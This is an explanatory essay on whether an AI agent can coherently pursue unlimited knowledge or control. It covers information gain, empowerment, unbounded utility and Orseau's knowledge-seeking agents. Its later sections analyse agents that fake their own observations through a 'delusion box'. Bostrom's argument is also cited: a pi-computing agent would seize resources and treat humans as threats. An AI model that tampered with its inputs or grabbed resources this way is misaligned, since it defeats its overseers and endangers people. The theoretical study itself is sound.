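# Whether open-ended acquisition of knowledge and control is a coherent goal for an artificial agent

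## What it means to seek knowledge and control without limit

A goal is open-ended if more of something always serves it better, so that the agent never has enough. For example, earning as much money as possible is an open-ended goal, while earning enough to pay the rent is not. Artificial intelligence researchers have paid special attention to two open-ended goals, knowledge of the world and control over it, because an agent could in principle pursue either one without a person to set it tasks or give it rewards. People often confuse the question of whether such a goal is coherent with the separate question of whether it is dangerous.

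Both goals have serious proponents. In 2011, the AI theorist Laurent Orseau defined an agent whose only aim is to learn about its environment. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues had already proposed "empowerment", a measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings, as a drive for organisms and robots with no particular task. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) fits both into one formal framework, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends empowerment to several agents. The best-known proponent of seeking knowledge is Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023 to build an AI whose overarching purpose would be to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). In October 2026 he still named curiosity and truth-seeking as the key to a safe AI, according to a Chinese digest of an interview (虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026).

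### Agents, utility and horizon

An agent's observations influence its actions, and its actions influence what it observes next. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) doubt that a machine lacking either influence counts as an agent. This definition is deliberately minimal, and even a thermostat meets it. An agent with goals must also rank outcomes.

Outcomes are usually ranked by utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Under uncertainty the agent compares probability-weighted averages, so an even chance of 10 or 0 counts as 5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives this number from outside as a reward signal. Aslanides (2016) contrasts this with a "utility agent" in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements many theoretical agents in software. A utility agent has its own utility function from the start and applies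 it to its history of actions and observations. An agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake is of this kind, so it needs no external reward for learning.

Most agents have goals that extend beyond the next moment, so their utilities must be summed over time. The horizon is how far into the future an agent counts outcomes when it chooses. A designer can set a fixed cut-off, or can discount each step's utility by multiplying it by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. Discounting sets no definite cut-off, so Aslanides uses an "effective horizon", which is the number of steps after which the rest of the future makes up at most some small share of the total. With a share of 10%, the effective horizon is 22 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 230 steps for a factor of 0.99.

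Two agents can both seek knowledge without limit and still pursue very different knowledge because they discount the future at different rates. Suppose an agent could spend a hundred steps building a telescope. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the first observation through it has a weight of about 0.37, and the project may well be worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003, and the agent will almost certainly observe whatever is nearby instead.

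An agent can want something for its own sake, as a final goal, or because it helps with something else, as an instrumental goal. Knowledge and control can each be either kind of goal, and control is useful for most other goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes that in standard models, the instrumental value of a piece of information is how much better the agent's decisions turn out, on average, with it than without it.

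Suppose a prize of 10 is behind one of two doors. An agent that wants the prize gets 5 on average by choosing blind and 10 by following a reliable tip, so the tip is worth 5 to it. A tip about whether the wallpaper behind the doors is green or blue is worth nothing to this agent, since it changes no decision. An agent whose final goal is knowledge would value the two tips equally if it was equally unsure about the prize and the wallpaper.

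### Knowledge in bits

To say "equally good" one needs a unit, and information theory supplies it. Entropy measures uncertainty before an observation arrives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, gloss it as the average surprise at the outcome. For possibilities with probabilities p, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a fair coin this gives −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. Four equally likely hypotheses give 2 bits, which matches the two well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the correct one.

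Information gain is the drop in that uncertainty when the agent observes something. Writing e for the observation, Aslanides defines it as

IG(e) = H(beliefs before e) − H(beliefs after e)

An agent choosing its next action can't know which e it will get, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its estimated probability. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) traces the idea of choosing experiments by this average to Lindley's work in 1956.

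Suppose a machine has exactly one of four equally likely faults. A reliable test that splits them two against two always leaves two possible faults, which reduces uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. A reliable test for one particular fault has a one-in-four chance of coming back positive, which gains the full 2 bits. Otherwise, three faults remain possible and the gain is only about 0.42 bits. The average gain from this second test is about 0.81 bits, so an agent that seeks knowledge and can run only one test picks the even split.

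(The averaging does real work here. A single observation can leave an agent less certain than before: someone 90% sure of a theory who meets strong contrary evidence and drops to 50% has a gain of −0.53 bits. For an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, the average over all possible observations is never negative.)

An observation can have high entropy and still yield no information gain, which matters when designing a curious machine. Each toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. But if the coin is fair under every hypothesis the agent considers, the result of a toss favours none of them, and the information gain is zero. An agent built to seek unpredictable observations would therefore watch coin tosses forever, while one built to seek information gain would move on to something else.

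Information gain is still a narrow proxy for what people mean by knowledge. It measures learning about wallpaper and learning about the structure of matter on the same scale. It also depends on the list of hypotheses the agent started with. Aslanides assumes that the true environment is on that list, and calls this the only strong assumption in the setup. If the assumption is false, an agent could reduce its uncertainty towards zero by becoming sure of something false, and this would count as learning.

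### Control in bits

Salge and colleagues open with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in sight and without working out how their lives would go in each case. What the corkscrew adds is options. Empowerment puts a number on options: how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In its simplest form, for an action A and the sensor reading S that follows it,

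empowerment = max I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S given A)

The quantity I is the mutual information between the action and the reading, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

For example, an agent might have two actions, switch up and switch down, and a lamp that always follows the switch. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the lamp is on half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so empowerment is also 1 bit. Cutting the wire reduces empowerment to 0. If the lamp follows the switch only nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

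When each action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. There are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but many end on the same square. On an open floor the agent can reach 61 squares, which gives it an empowerment of 5.9 bits. At the dead end of a long corridor it can reach only 6, which gives 2.6 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore leaves corridors without being instructed to avoid them.

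Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even while parked. The measure excludes influence the agent can't perceive, so better sensors can raise empowerment just as stronger motors can. Later researchers have mostly generalised the formula. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces its development from a 2005 version for fixed sequences of actions to versions for agents that react to feedback as they act.

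"Seeking control" can mean seeking many distinguishable effects or seeking the ability to get what one wants. Empowerment measures only the number of distinguishable effects, which is a serious gap if it is used to measure control in the everyday sense. If one prisoner has ten independent light switches and another has only the key to the cell, the switches have 1,024 distinguishable settings, or 10 bits, while the key, over a single step, gives 1 bit (locked or unlocked). Over a longer horizon the key may give more, since there is more to do outside. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have over one that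 would let the person attain any of those goals.

### What "open-ended" adds

Nothing so far rules out an agent that gathers a million bits and stops. Such an agent has a large but finite target. It might behave exactly like an open-ended agent for a very long time before stopping at the millionth bit, but the two differ earlier in what they would accept in exchange for the remaining bits. The million-bit agent can decide this by how much it values being finished, which the open-ended agent can't do because it has no finished state.

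An agent's goal can be unlimited even if its utility function is bounded or its situation limits how much it can gain. If an agent's utility for n bits is 1 − 1/(n + 1), its utility can never exceed 1, but every further bit still increases it slightly. An agent choosing among four hypotheses can gain at most 2 bits in total, and an agent with two possible actions per step can have at most 10 bits of empowerment over ten steps. These agents stop at those maximums only because nothing more is available, and they would seek more if they were given a fifth hypothesis or a third action.

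In a rich enough world, an agent may never run out of things to learn. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Once that Tuesday passes, the same hypothesis can be framed around the following Tuesday, so some uncertainty always remains.

An agent may seek resources without limit as an instrumental means to a limited final goal, so endless acquisition doesn't prove that the final goal is open-ended. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check its count, and then to verify those checks, because each test slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and nothing else competes for its effort.

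In machine learning, "open-ended" usually describes a process rather than a goal. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended if, from time to time over an infinite horizon, it produces things an observer finds novel. A system could meet this definition while pursuing one modest, achievable goal after another.

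### Three senses of "coherent"

When someone calls a goal incoherent, they may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one leaves the others standing.

The objection may be that an agent can't use the goal to determine which of two options is better. Unlimited goals can have this problem when the time horizon is also unlimited. Suppose one plan yields one bit of information a day forever and another yields two. Without discounting, both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't rank the second plan higher, even though it is clearly better. Discounting later gains fixes this. Comparing long-run averages does too, but by that measure an agent loses nothing if it idles for the first thousand years. In this example, the problem seems to lie in how the gains are added up rather than in the goal itself.

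Another possible objection is that an agent cannot pursue knowledge and control together. The two can conflict. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with many options and little understanding of its environment is fully satisfactory by the standard of empowerment, while curiosity would lead it to explore. But goals can compete without being incoherent. People want both money and free time, and they decide roughly how much of one to give up for the other. To show that an agent can't coherently want both knowledge and control, one would have to show that no such trade-off gives sensible choices, or that gaining one always destroys the other.

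The remaining objection is that pursuing the goal destroys the means of pursuing it. A curious agent that tests a bridge by driving across it may be destroyed if the bridge collapses, leaving it unable to use what it learned. Seeking empowerment gives an agent some protection against this, because an agent that no longer exists has no influence. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

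In *Open-Ended Motivations*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that an open-ended intelligence, which both maintains itself as an individual and outgrows what it currently is, would not cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy its own individuality. This doesn't rule out the danger, since he grants that a machine that did so might be possible and says only that it would be better thought of as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, than as a general intelligence. An agent making paperclips would also have an instrumental reason to keep itself running for as long as it was useful, and could turn itself into paperclips last.

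The three complaints concern whether the goal is coherent, which is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. This goal gives guidance because more digits are better, it has no parts that could conflict, and pursuing it gives the agent reason to protect its computers. Yet Bostrom argues that in many situations such an agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove potential threats, and that human beings might be threats and are certainly made of physical resources. An incoherent goal can also be dangerous, since an agent whose project will eventually wreck its own machinery can do a great deal of damage to everyone else first.

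## Whether an unlimited goal gives an agent anything to aim at

In standard decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. If its goal is unlimited, there may be no such option. The philosopher John Pollock raised this problem in 1983 with the example of a bottle of "EverBetter" wine, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it, but EverBetter wine improves forever. Whatever day the owner picks, the next day would have been better, so an owner who keeps waiting for a better day never drinks it.

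Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version that involves no waiting. God offers to let you live for any finite time you name, and more life is always better. They think there is no answer to what you should name, but they treat two cases differently. If your utility has a ceiling, "name a very large number" is decent advice. With a utility of 1 − 1/n for n years, for example, naming a thousand gets you within a thousandth of the ceiling. If your utility rises in step with the years and has no ceiling, no number counts as large except by an arbitrary standard. You can then only rank the choices, with two years better than one.

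An unlimited goal still gives an agent some guidance, because it ranks options. The agent can often tell which of two plans is better, and it can certainly rule out asking for zero years. But it lacks a reason to stop comparing plans and act.

### An agent that never starts

This matters more when control is a means to knowledge. Imagine an agent that wants only knowledge and spends each year building telescopes, computers and power stations. At any time it can stop building for good and study, and if it stops after n years it will collect 100n bits. One more year of building always adds 100 bits. So every plan to build for n years and then study is worse than the plan with n + 1 years, while the plan to build forever collects nothing. (An agent that also valued control for its own sake would at least have the power stations.)

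Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help this agent, because any schedule it draws up will include a year in which it would gain by doing something else. If it expects to study next year, it does better to build now, but if it expects to build forever, it does better to study now.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar case to show that a ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee a best plan. Their agent receives a one-time reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. No outcome is worth more than 1, yet pressing one step later is always better, and never pressing is worth nothing. This utility function is not continuous. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a negligible difference to total utility, but here pressing the button very late is still worth almost 1 more than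 never pressing it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment.

An agent that can commit itself in advance can avoid the worst outcome. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any particular piece leaves her better off. If she can bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she does well. If she can't, and she is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. On their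 view, she is then expelled because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of individually attractive trades that ends in a sure loss, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

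Binding an artificial agent to a stopping point may be easy, since its designer can write "stop building after ten years" into the program. But the goal of acquiring knowledge gives the designer no reason to choose ten years over eleven.

### Discounting, deadlines and "good enough"

Discounting gives the building agent a best plan, which it will still endorse when the time comes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, its 100n bits are worth 100n × 0.9ⁿ, which peaks at about 349 after nine or ten years (the two tie). A factor of 0.99 moves the peak to 99 or 100 years.

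Discounting works here only because the agent's haul grows slowly. If each year of building increased the haul by 20%, its discounted value would still rise by 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and the agent would build forever. So neither discounting nor a ceiling is a guarantee by itself, but discounting guarantees continuity if there is also a limit on how much the agent can gain in any one step.

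A deadline also works if it is a fixed date. An agent that cares only about the next fifty years, and needs one year for study, should build for forty-nine years and study in the fiftieth. But if the fifty years always run from the present, the agent finds every January that the best plan is to build for another forty-nine years, so it never studies.

The remaining reply is that agents don't need a best plan. Pollock came to think that sophisticated agents in the real world hardly ever have one, whatever their goals. His example in *Against Optimality* is an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Delivering to the first office uses fewer resources. But delivering to the second and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering to the first, and delivering to the first and then recharging is better still. Since the robot can always add another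 worthwhile errand, no plan of this kind is best.

Planning its whole life at once would not solve the robot's problem either. An agent that tracks only 300 yes-or-no properties of its surroundings would have to choose an action for each of 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. He proposes instead that the agent merge its adopted plans into one master plan and change it whenever it finds an improvement. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) describes this as a process that never terminates and has no precise target.

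A goal can be coherent without having a best plan, as delivering documents shows. *The Unreal Problem of No Best World* likewise concludes that an ideally rational agent faces no problem of rational choice merely because no world is best. This seems right as far as it goes, but the building agent has a worse problem than the robot. The robot's improved plans still deliver the document, while each improvement to the building agent's plan postpones the study that the building was for. The building agent has to settle for some amount as good enough (satisficing), but without a ceiling or a penalty for delay it has no standard for what counts as enough.

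### When the averages don't exist

Unbounded utility causes another problem when an agent is unsure what will happen. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and pays out 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The probability of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length contributes exactly 1 to the average payout:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The prize could be knowledge instead of money, in an archive that holds 2 bits with probability ½, 4 bits with probability ¼, and so on. An agent whose utility is the number of bits it learns would give up any fixed amount of knowledge for access to this archive. It would also rate a one-in-a-million chance of access as highly as certain access, because both have infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded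 value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

Such an agent can also pay to swap one thing for another and then pay to swap back. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a lottery ticket A will be worth 1, 2, 4, 8 dollars or some higher power of two, with probabilities that make its average value infinite. Before the draw, the organisers offer to swap it for ticket B for a one-cent fee. B will be worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7 (or 2 dollars for certain if A is worth 1). Whatever A turns out to be worth, B is worth at least 8/7 of that on average, so the owner pays the cent. But whatever B turns out to be worth, A is also worth at least 8/7 of that on average, so the owner pays another cent to swap back and ends up with the original ticket and two cents less.

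de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that assigns some probability to every computable environment and applies its utility function to what it perceives. If the utility function is unbounded above, and a program can find experiences that exceed any given level of utility, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function is also unbounded below, and a program can find experiences that fall below any given level, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) contains a simpler result of the same kind: a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

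Expected utility can diverge because large numbers can have short descriptions. A universal prior gives a world less probability the longer the program needed to generate it. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* considers a program that contains a number m. Writing m down takes about log₂ m bits, which divides the world's probability by about m. But the program can use m to compute a vastly larger number and produce that much utility. With m at one million, the probability falls by a factor of a million, while the utility could be a one followed by a million zeros. Multiplying probability by utility for each m and adding the results gives a sum that diverges. More evidence doesn't help, because programs like this can reproduce everything the agent has observed so far before they produce the utility.

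De Blanc suggests several solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses, and calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest. But an agent with utility 1 − 1/(n + 1) for n bits has a utility of 0.999 once it holds 999 bits, so it would refuse a coin toss between losing everything and gaining a trillion more. Some people might consider that caution sensible, but Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to impose it on everyone, and they call a ban on unbounded utilities a "craven line of retreat". They describe a Methuselah who would pay more than a dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life is long enough. His preferences seem coherent, and they require an unbounded utility function.

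Methuselah's preferences may well be coherent as a list of comparisons between simple gambles. But De Blanc's theorem implies that an agent with preferences like these and a universal prior can't choose by expected utility.

### How much there is to learn

Knowledge may have a ceiling even if nobody puts one into the utility function. Write H₀ for the entropy of the agent's beliefs at the start and Hₙ for their entropy after n observations. When the agent's successive information gains are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

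(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

Entropy can't be negative, so the total information gain, and therefore the expected total, can't exceed the agent's initial entropy, H₀. With eight equally likely worlds, H₀ is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three perfect tests would cut the eight worlds to four, then two, then one, after which further observation would add no information.

(This assumes that the agent never forgets. An agent that could erase its record of a coin and look again would gain another bit every time, so it would matter a great deal whether its designer rewarded the knowledge it holds or the number of times it learns something.)

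The limit on how much information an agent can expect to gain can be low even when there are infinitely many possible worlds. If their probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the entropy is only 2 bits. Some uncertainty always remains, such as whether emeralds might turn blue after next Tuesday, but it can shrink fast enough for the total information gained to stay finite.

Other priors have infinite entropy. One example divides the possible worlds into batches, with 2ᵏ equally likely worlds in batch k, and assigns batch k a total probability of about 0.61/k². These probabilities add up to 1. Identifying a world within batch k takes k bits, so the batch contributes 0.61/k² × k = 0.61/k bits to the average. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the entropy is infinite.

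Universal priors that weight each world by 2 to the power of minus its shortest program's length behave in much this way. A program has to indicate where it ends as well as what it does, and for a description of k bits that costs roughly another 2 log₂ k bits. This is what makes the probability of each batch fall like 1/k². An agent with such a prior has no ceiling on what it can expect to learn. (De Blanc's example of a universal prior is different. It gives the program numbered i a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, which falls fast enough to keep the entropy finite.)

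With infinite entropy, the drop in uncertainty is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Expected gain can instead be calculated as the mutual information between the observation and the world, which can't exceed the entropy of the observation. A sensor with 1,024 possible readings therefore yields at most 10 bits per step on average, whatever the prior. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total the agent can expect is at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 bits, and steps more than a hundred away contribute less than 0.003 of a bit. This satisfies Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition, so a best policy exists. The fixed sensor also rules out the ever-growing gains that gave the building agent a reason to keep building.

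### An agent inside its world

All of this treats the agent as an ideal reasoner outside the world it studies. A real agent is part of its world and has finite memory. A memory of M bits has 2ᴹ possible states. If the world contains that memory and even one more independent bit, it has at least 2ᴹ⁺¹ states, so the memory can't fully describe every state the world might be in. The agent therefore can't know every detail of a world that can't be compressed, but it could still know the laws of nature, which might fit on a page, or know a very regular world completely.

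Some machine learning researchers use the name "big world hypothesis" for the claim that the world is bigger than the agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, build this claim into their mathematics by making the agent a finite patch of a larger computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours and can together simulate any computer. They prove that an agent made from a finite patch can't produce some patterns of behaviour, however large the patch.

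Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's behaviour over the next T steps, minus the length of the shortest such program that can also use the agent's past behaviour. The agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable from its past. Its capacity limits its score, and it can always use extra capacity to score higher. They prove, using an approximation based on prediction errors, that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could.

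Interactivity is thus an open-ended goal that gives usable guidance, partly because of its horizon of T steps. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves of actions, while networks with a standard nonlinearity collapsed. These waves are quite different from what most people mean by knowledge, and the test had no outside world to learn about.

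An agent also can't always predict its own behavior. Suppose a machine must announce at noon whether its lamp will be on at one o'clock, and its wiring then sets the lamp to the opposite of the announcement. The machine will be wrong whatever it announces, and more memory won't help, although a silent observer could predict the lamp easily. The physicist David Wolpert has proved general results of this kind about devices that observe, predict or remember. One is that two devices can't each reliably infer the other's answers if their questions can vary independently. These results show that there are facts a given agent can't learn, though it may still be able to learn a lot about itself.

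Physics also limits the total. Seth Lloyd, who works on the physics of computation, estimated in 2002 that the universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far, on about 10⁹⁰ bits (leaving gravity aside). Pollock's complete plan for 300 properties would fill all those bits even if each situation took only one. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, an agent leaving Earth could reach only a finite amount of matter and energy.

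Unbounded utility is a problem in practice even though no agent could get an unbounded amount of anything, because an agent's expectations depend on what it believes is possible. An agent with a universal prior gives some probability to worlds where Lloyd's figures are wrong, and de Blanc's theorem applies however small that probability is. To get finite expectations, the designer has to build a limit into the utility function, the set of hypotheses or the sensors.

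"Learn as much as you can", with no date and no discount, therefore fails as an instruction wherever more preparation always lets the agent learn more later. A ceiling on utility helps only if the agent will settle for coming close to it. If the agent's sensors have a fixed range, "Learn as much as you can by 2100" works, and so does maximizing a discounted total of what it learns. An agent that can keep adding motors and sensors can also keep raising its maximum empowerment, so the goal of control then needs a date or a discount too. The versions that work can still be open-ended, because one more bit is always better. But they require an agent that cares less about the distant future, or not at all about what happens after a certain date, and many people who find the growth of knowledge inspiring would not want to give up that concern for the future.

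## Proofs about agents that want only to know

An agent that has fixed sensors and discounts the future has a best plan for learning as much as it can. Since 2011, a small group of theorists, most of them co-authors of AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, has studied what that plan contains and whether the agent survives it. Their agents have unlimited computing power and consider every computable world, so when one does something foolish, a lack of computing power is not the reason.

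### An agent without a teacher

AIXI does whatever it expects to bring the most reward, and the reward comes from outside. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) objects that a "teacher" must therefore decide what to reward, so AIXI is not fully autonomous. AIXI also explores too little in some situations and so settles into poor behaviour. Orseau's agent keeps AIXI's way of forming beliefs and making plans but seeks knowledge instead of reward.

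Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from the same year, define this agent in a few lines. It starts with a list of programs, each of which is a complete candidate for the world: given the agent's actions, the program prints the observations that would follow. Each program has a prior probability, usually higher for shorter programs. As observations come in, the agent crosses off every program that would have printed something else. If ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs still standing after a history h, the agent's utility is

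u(h) = −ρ(h)

so the more it rules out, the better it does.

Suppose four programs have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. One experiment separates the first program from the other three. Whatever the result, programs with a total prior probability of ½ remain, so the expected utility is −½. Another experiment separates the first two programs from the last two. The remaining programs have a total prior probability of ¾ with probability ¾, and of ¼ with probability ¼, so the expected utility is −(9/16 + 1/16), or about −0.63. The agent runs the first experiment, which splits the probability evenly, as an agent counting bits would.

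The agent applies this utility only at the moment a fixed number of steps, m, from now, and ignores every moment before that. A long journey on which it learns little doesn't lower its utility, as long as the journey ends in time. But with each step the agent takes, that moment also moves one step later, like the deadline that kept the building agent from ever studying.

Orseau proved that, for a class of horizons, the agent eventually does as well as one with the same utility that knew the true world from the start. (The informed agent uses its knowledge only to plan. Its score still depends on which programs its observations rule out, since otherwise it would have nothing to gain.) The goal also removes a standard difficulty of reinforcement learning, which is that a reward-seeking agent must divide its time between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones. An agent that wants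 only knowledge doesn't face this trade-off because exploring is how it gets what it wants, as Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

### When noise counts as news

The programs in the 2011 version are deterministic, so the result of a coin toss is a digit already written into the world's program, and each toss rules out about half of the remaining candidate programs. By its own standard, the agent is right to be fascinated, since it is learning which digits its world contains. In a world with real randomness, though, it will never finish. Orseau admitted to Muehlhauser that the agent might watch static on a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

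Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repair the fault by allowing hypotheses that involve chance and by giving the agent utility only for changes in its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show where the two versions part. Write w for the agent's credence in a hypothesis ν, and ν(e) for the probability that ν gives to an observation e. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average

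ξ(e) = Σ w ν(e)

An observation can be improbable by this formula because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the outcome is random under the hypotheses it believes. An entropy-seeking agent receives −log ξ(e), or −ξ(e) in the 2011 form, and neither quantity distinguishes ignorance from chance. An information-seeking agent receives information gain, which measures only changes in w.

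Two coins illustrate the difference. Each agent knows that one coin is fair and that the other is bent and lands the same way nine times in ten, but not whether the bent coin favours heads or tails. The table gives the number of bits each agent expects from its next toss.

| | Fair coin | Bent coin, first toss | Bent coin, after one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy seeker | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Information seeker | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

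At first the entropy seeker is indifferent, because both coins are equally unpredictable to it. If it tosses the bent coin and sees a head, it becomes 90% sure that this coin favours heads. The fair coin is now less predictable than the bent one, so the entropy seeker tosses only the fair coin from then on. It never becomes more than 90% sure which side the bent coin favours, which was the only thing there was to learn. The information seeker keeps tossing the bent coin, and its expected information gains shrink and add up to one bit, the amount needed to settle which side the coin favours.

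Aslanides and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in small simulated mazes where one tile pays out with a probability of three in four. Once the entropy seekers found this tile, they stayed there because it was the only source of randomness left. They also get stuck on a tile built to emit pure noise. The information seeker did only slightly better when the location of the paying tile was the one thing it didn't know. Once it learned the location, it had no reason to prefer any action and wandered at random. It did much better than the entropy seekers when the agents had to learn the contents of every tile. In one illustrated run, it found the paying tile early, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

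### What the information seeker learns, and what it does about traps

Orseau and colleagues prove that their knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. AIXI, which seeks reward, has no such guarantee. If a reward-seeking agent settles on one restaurant, it will learn what to expect there but may stay permanently wrong about the one across the street.

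They also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and their toy experiments agreed with the theory. An agent that wanted to predict well might choose a trap, such as a pit where it saw the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect. The information seeker places no value on such a pit, as Orseau explained to Muehlhauser, because an unchanging view teaches it nothing.

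That result is easy to overinterpret. By definition, an agent has no reason to enter what it knows to be a trap, but an agent that only suspects a trap has some reason to enter, because it would learn whether it was right. Suppose that the rooms around an agent hold 2 bits, and that a one-way door is equally likely to lead to a sealed cell or to a library with 10 bits and a way back to the rooms. If the agent goes through the door at once, it gains 1 bit by learning where the door leads, and half the time it gains 12 more, for an average of 7. If it searches the rooms first, it averages 2 + 1 + 5 = 8. An agent that doesn't discount future gains will therefore search the rooms before it tries the door.

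Then it will try the door, because staying is now worth nothing. It would do this even if it were 99% sure that the door led to the cell, since settling the question is worth about 0.08 bits and the 1% chance of reaching the library is worth about another 0.1. In this mathematics, an agent in a trap still receives observations, even if they are blank, so it counts as having learned the answer. A patient information seeker leaves dangerous experiments until last, but an impatient one might try them sooner.

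### The delusion box

Another weakness of most goals is that an agent can interfere with its own senses. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. The agent can send the box any program, and the box uses that program to rewrite the agent's observations before they arrive. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

The reward seeker would use the box, since its reward is part of what it observes. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 if it leaves the box alone, and the maximum is 1. If P is the probability that there is a box, using it gives an expected average reward of at least P. Not using it gives at most 0.5P + (1 − P), even assuming that a world without a box gives the maximum reward. So the agent uses the box once P exceeds two thirds.

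A goal seeker will choose the box at a much lower value of P. In this model, it can recognise success only by a pattern in its observations, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. If three faked observations would complete the pattern and the honest way takes ten steps, the box has the higher expected value whenever P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A prediction seeker makes the box produce monotonous observations, which it then predicts correctly every time. Both of these agents stop observing the world when they use the box this way, while the reward seeker can fake its reward and still observe the world.

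The knowledge seeker has little use for the box because it gains by ruling out candidate worlds. If the agent chooses what the box shows, every world with a box produces the same observations, so faked observations can never bring ρ(h) below the total probability of those worlds. Real observations can bring it lower, so the agent prefers them. Orseau explained the idea more simply to Muehlhauser, saying that you can't surprise yourself with something you already know. He wasn't certain, but thought this might be the only non-trivial utility function that gives an agent little reason to fake its observations.

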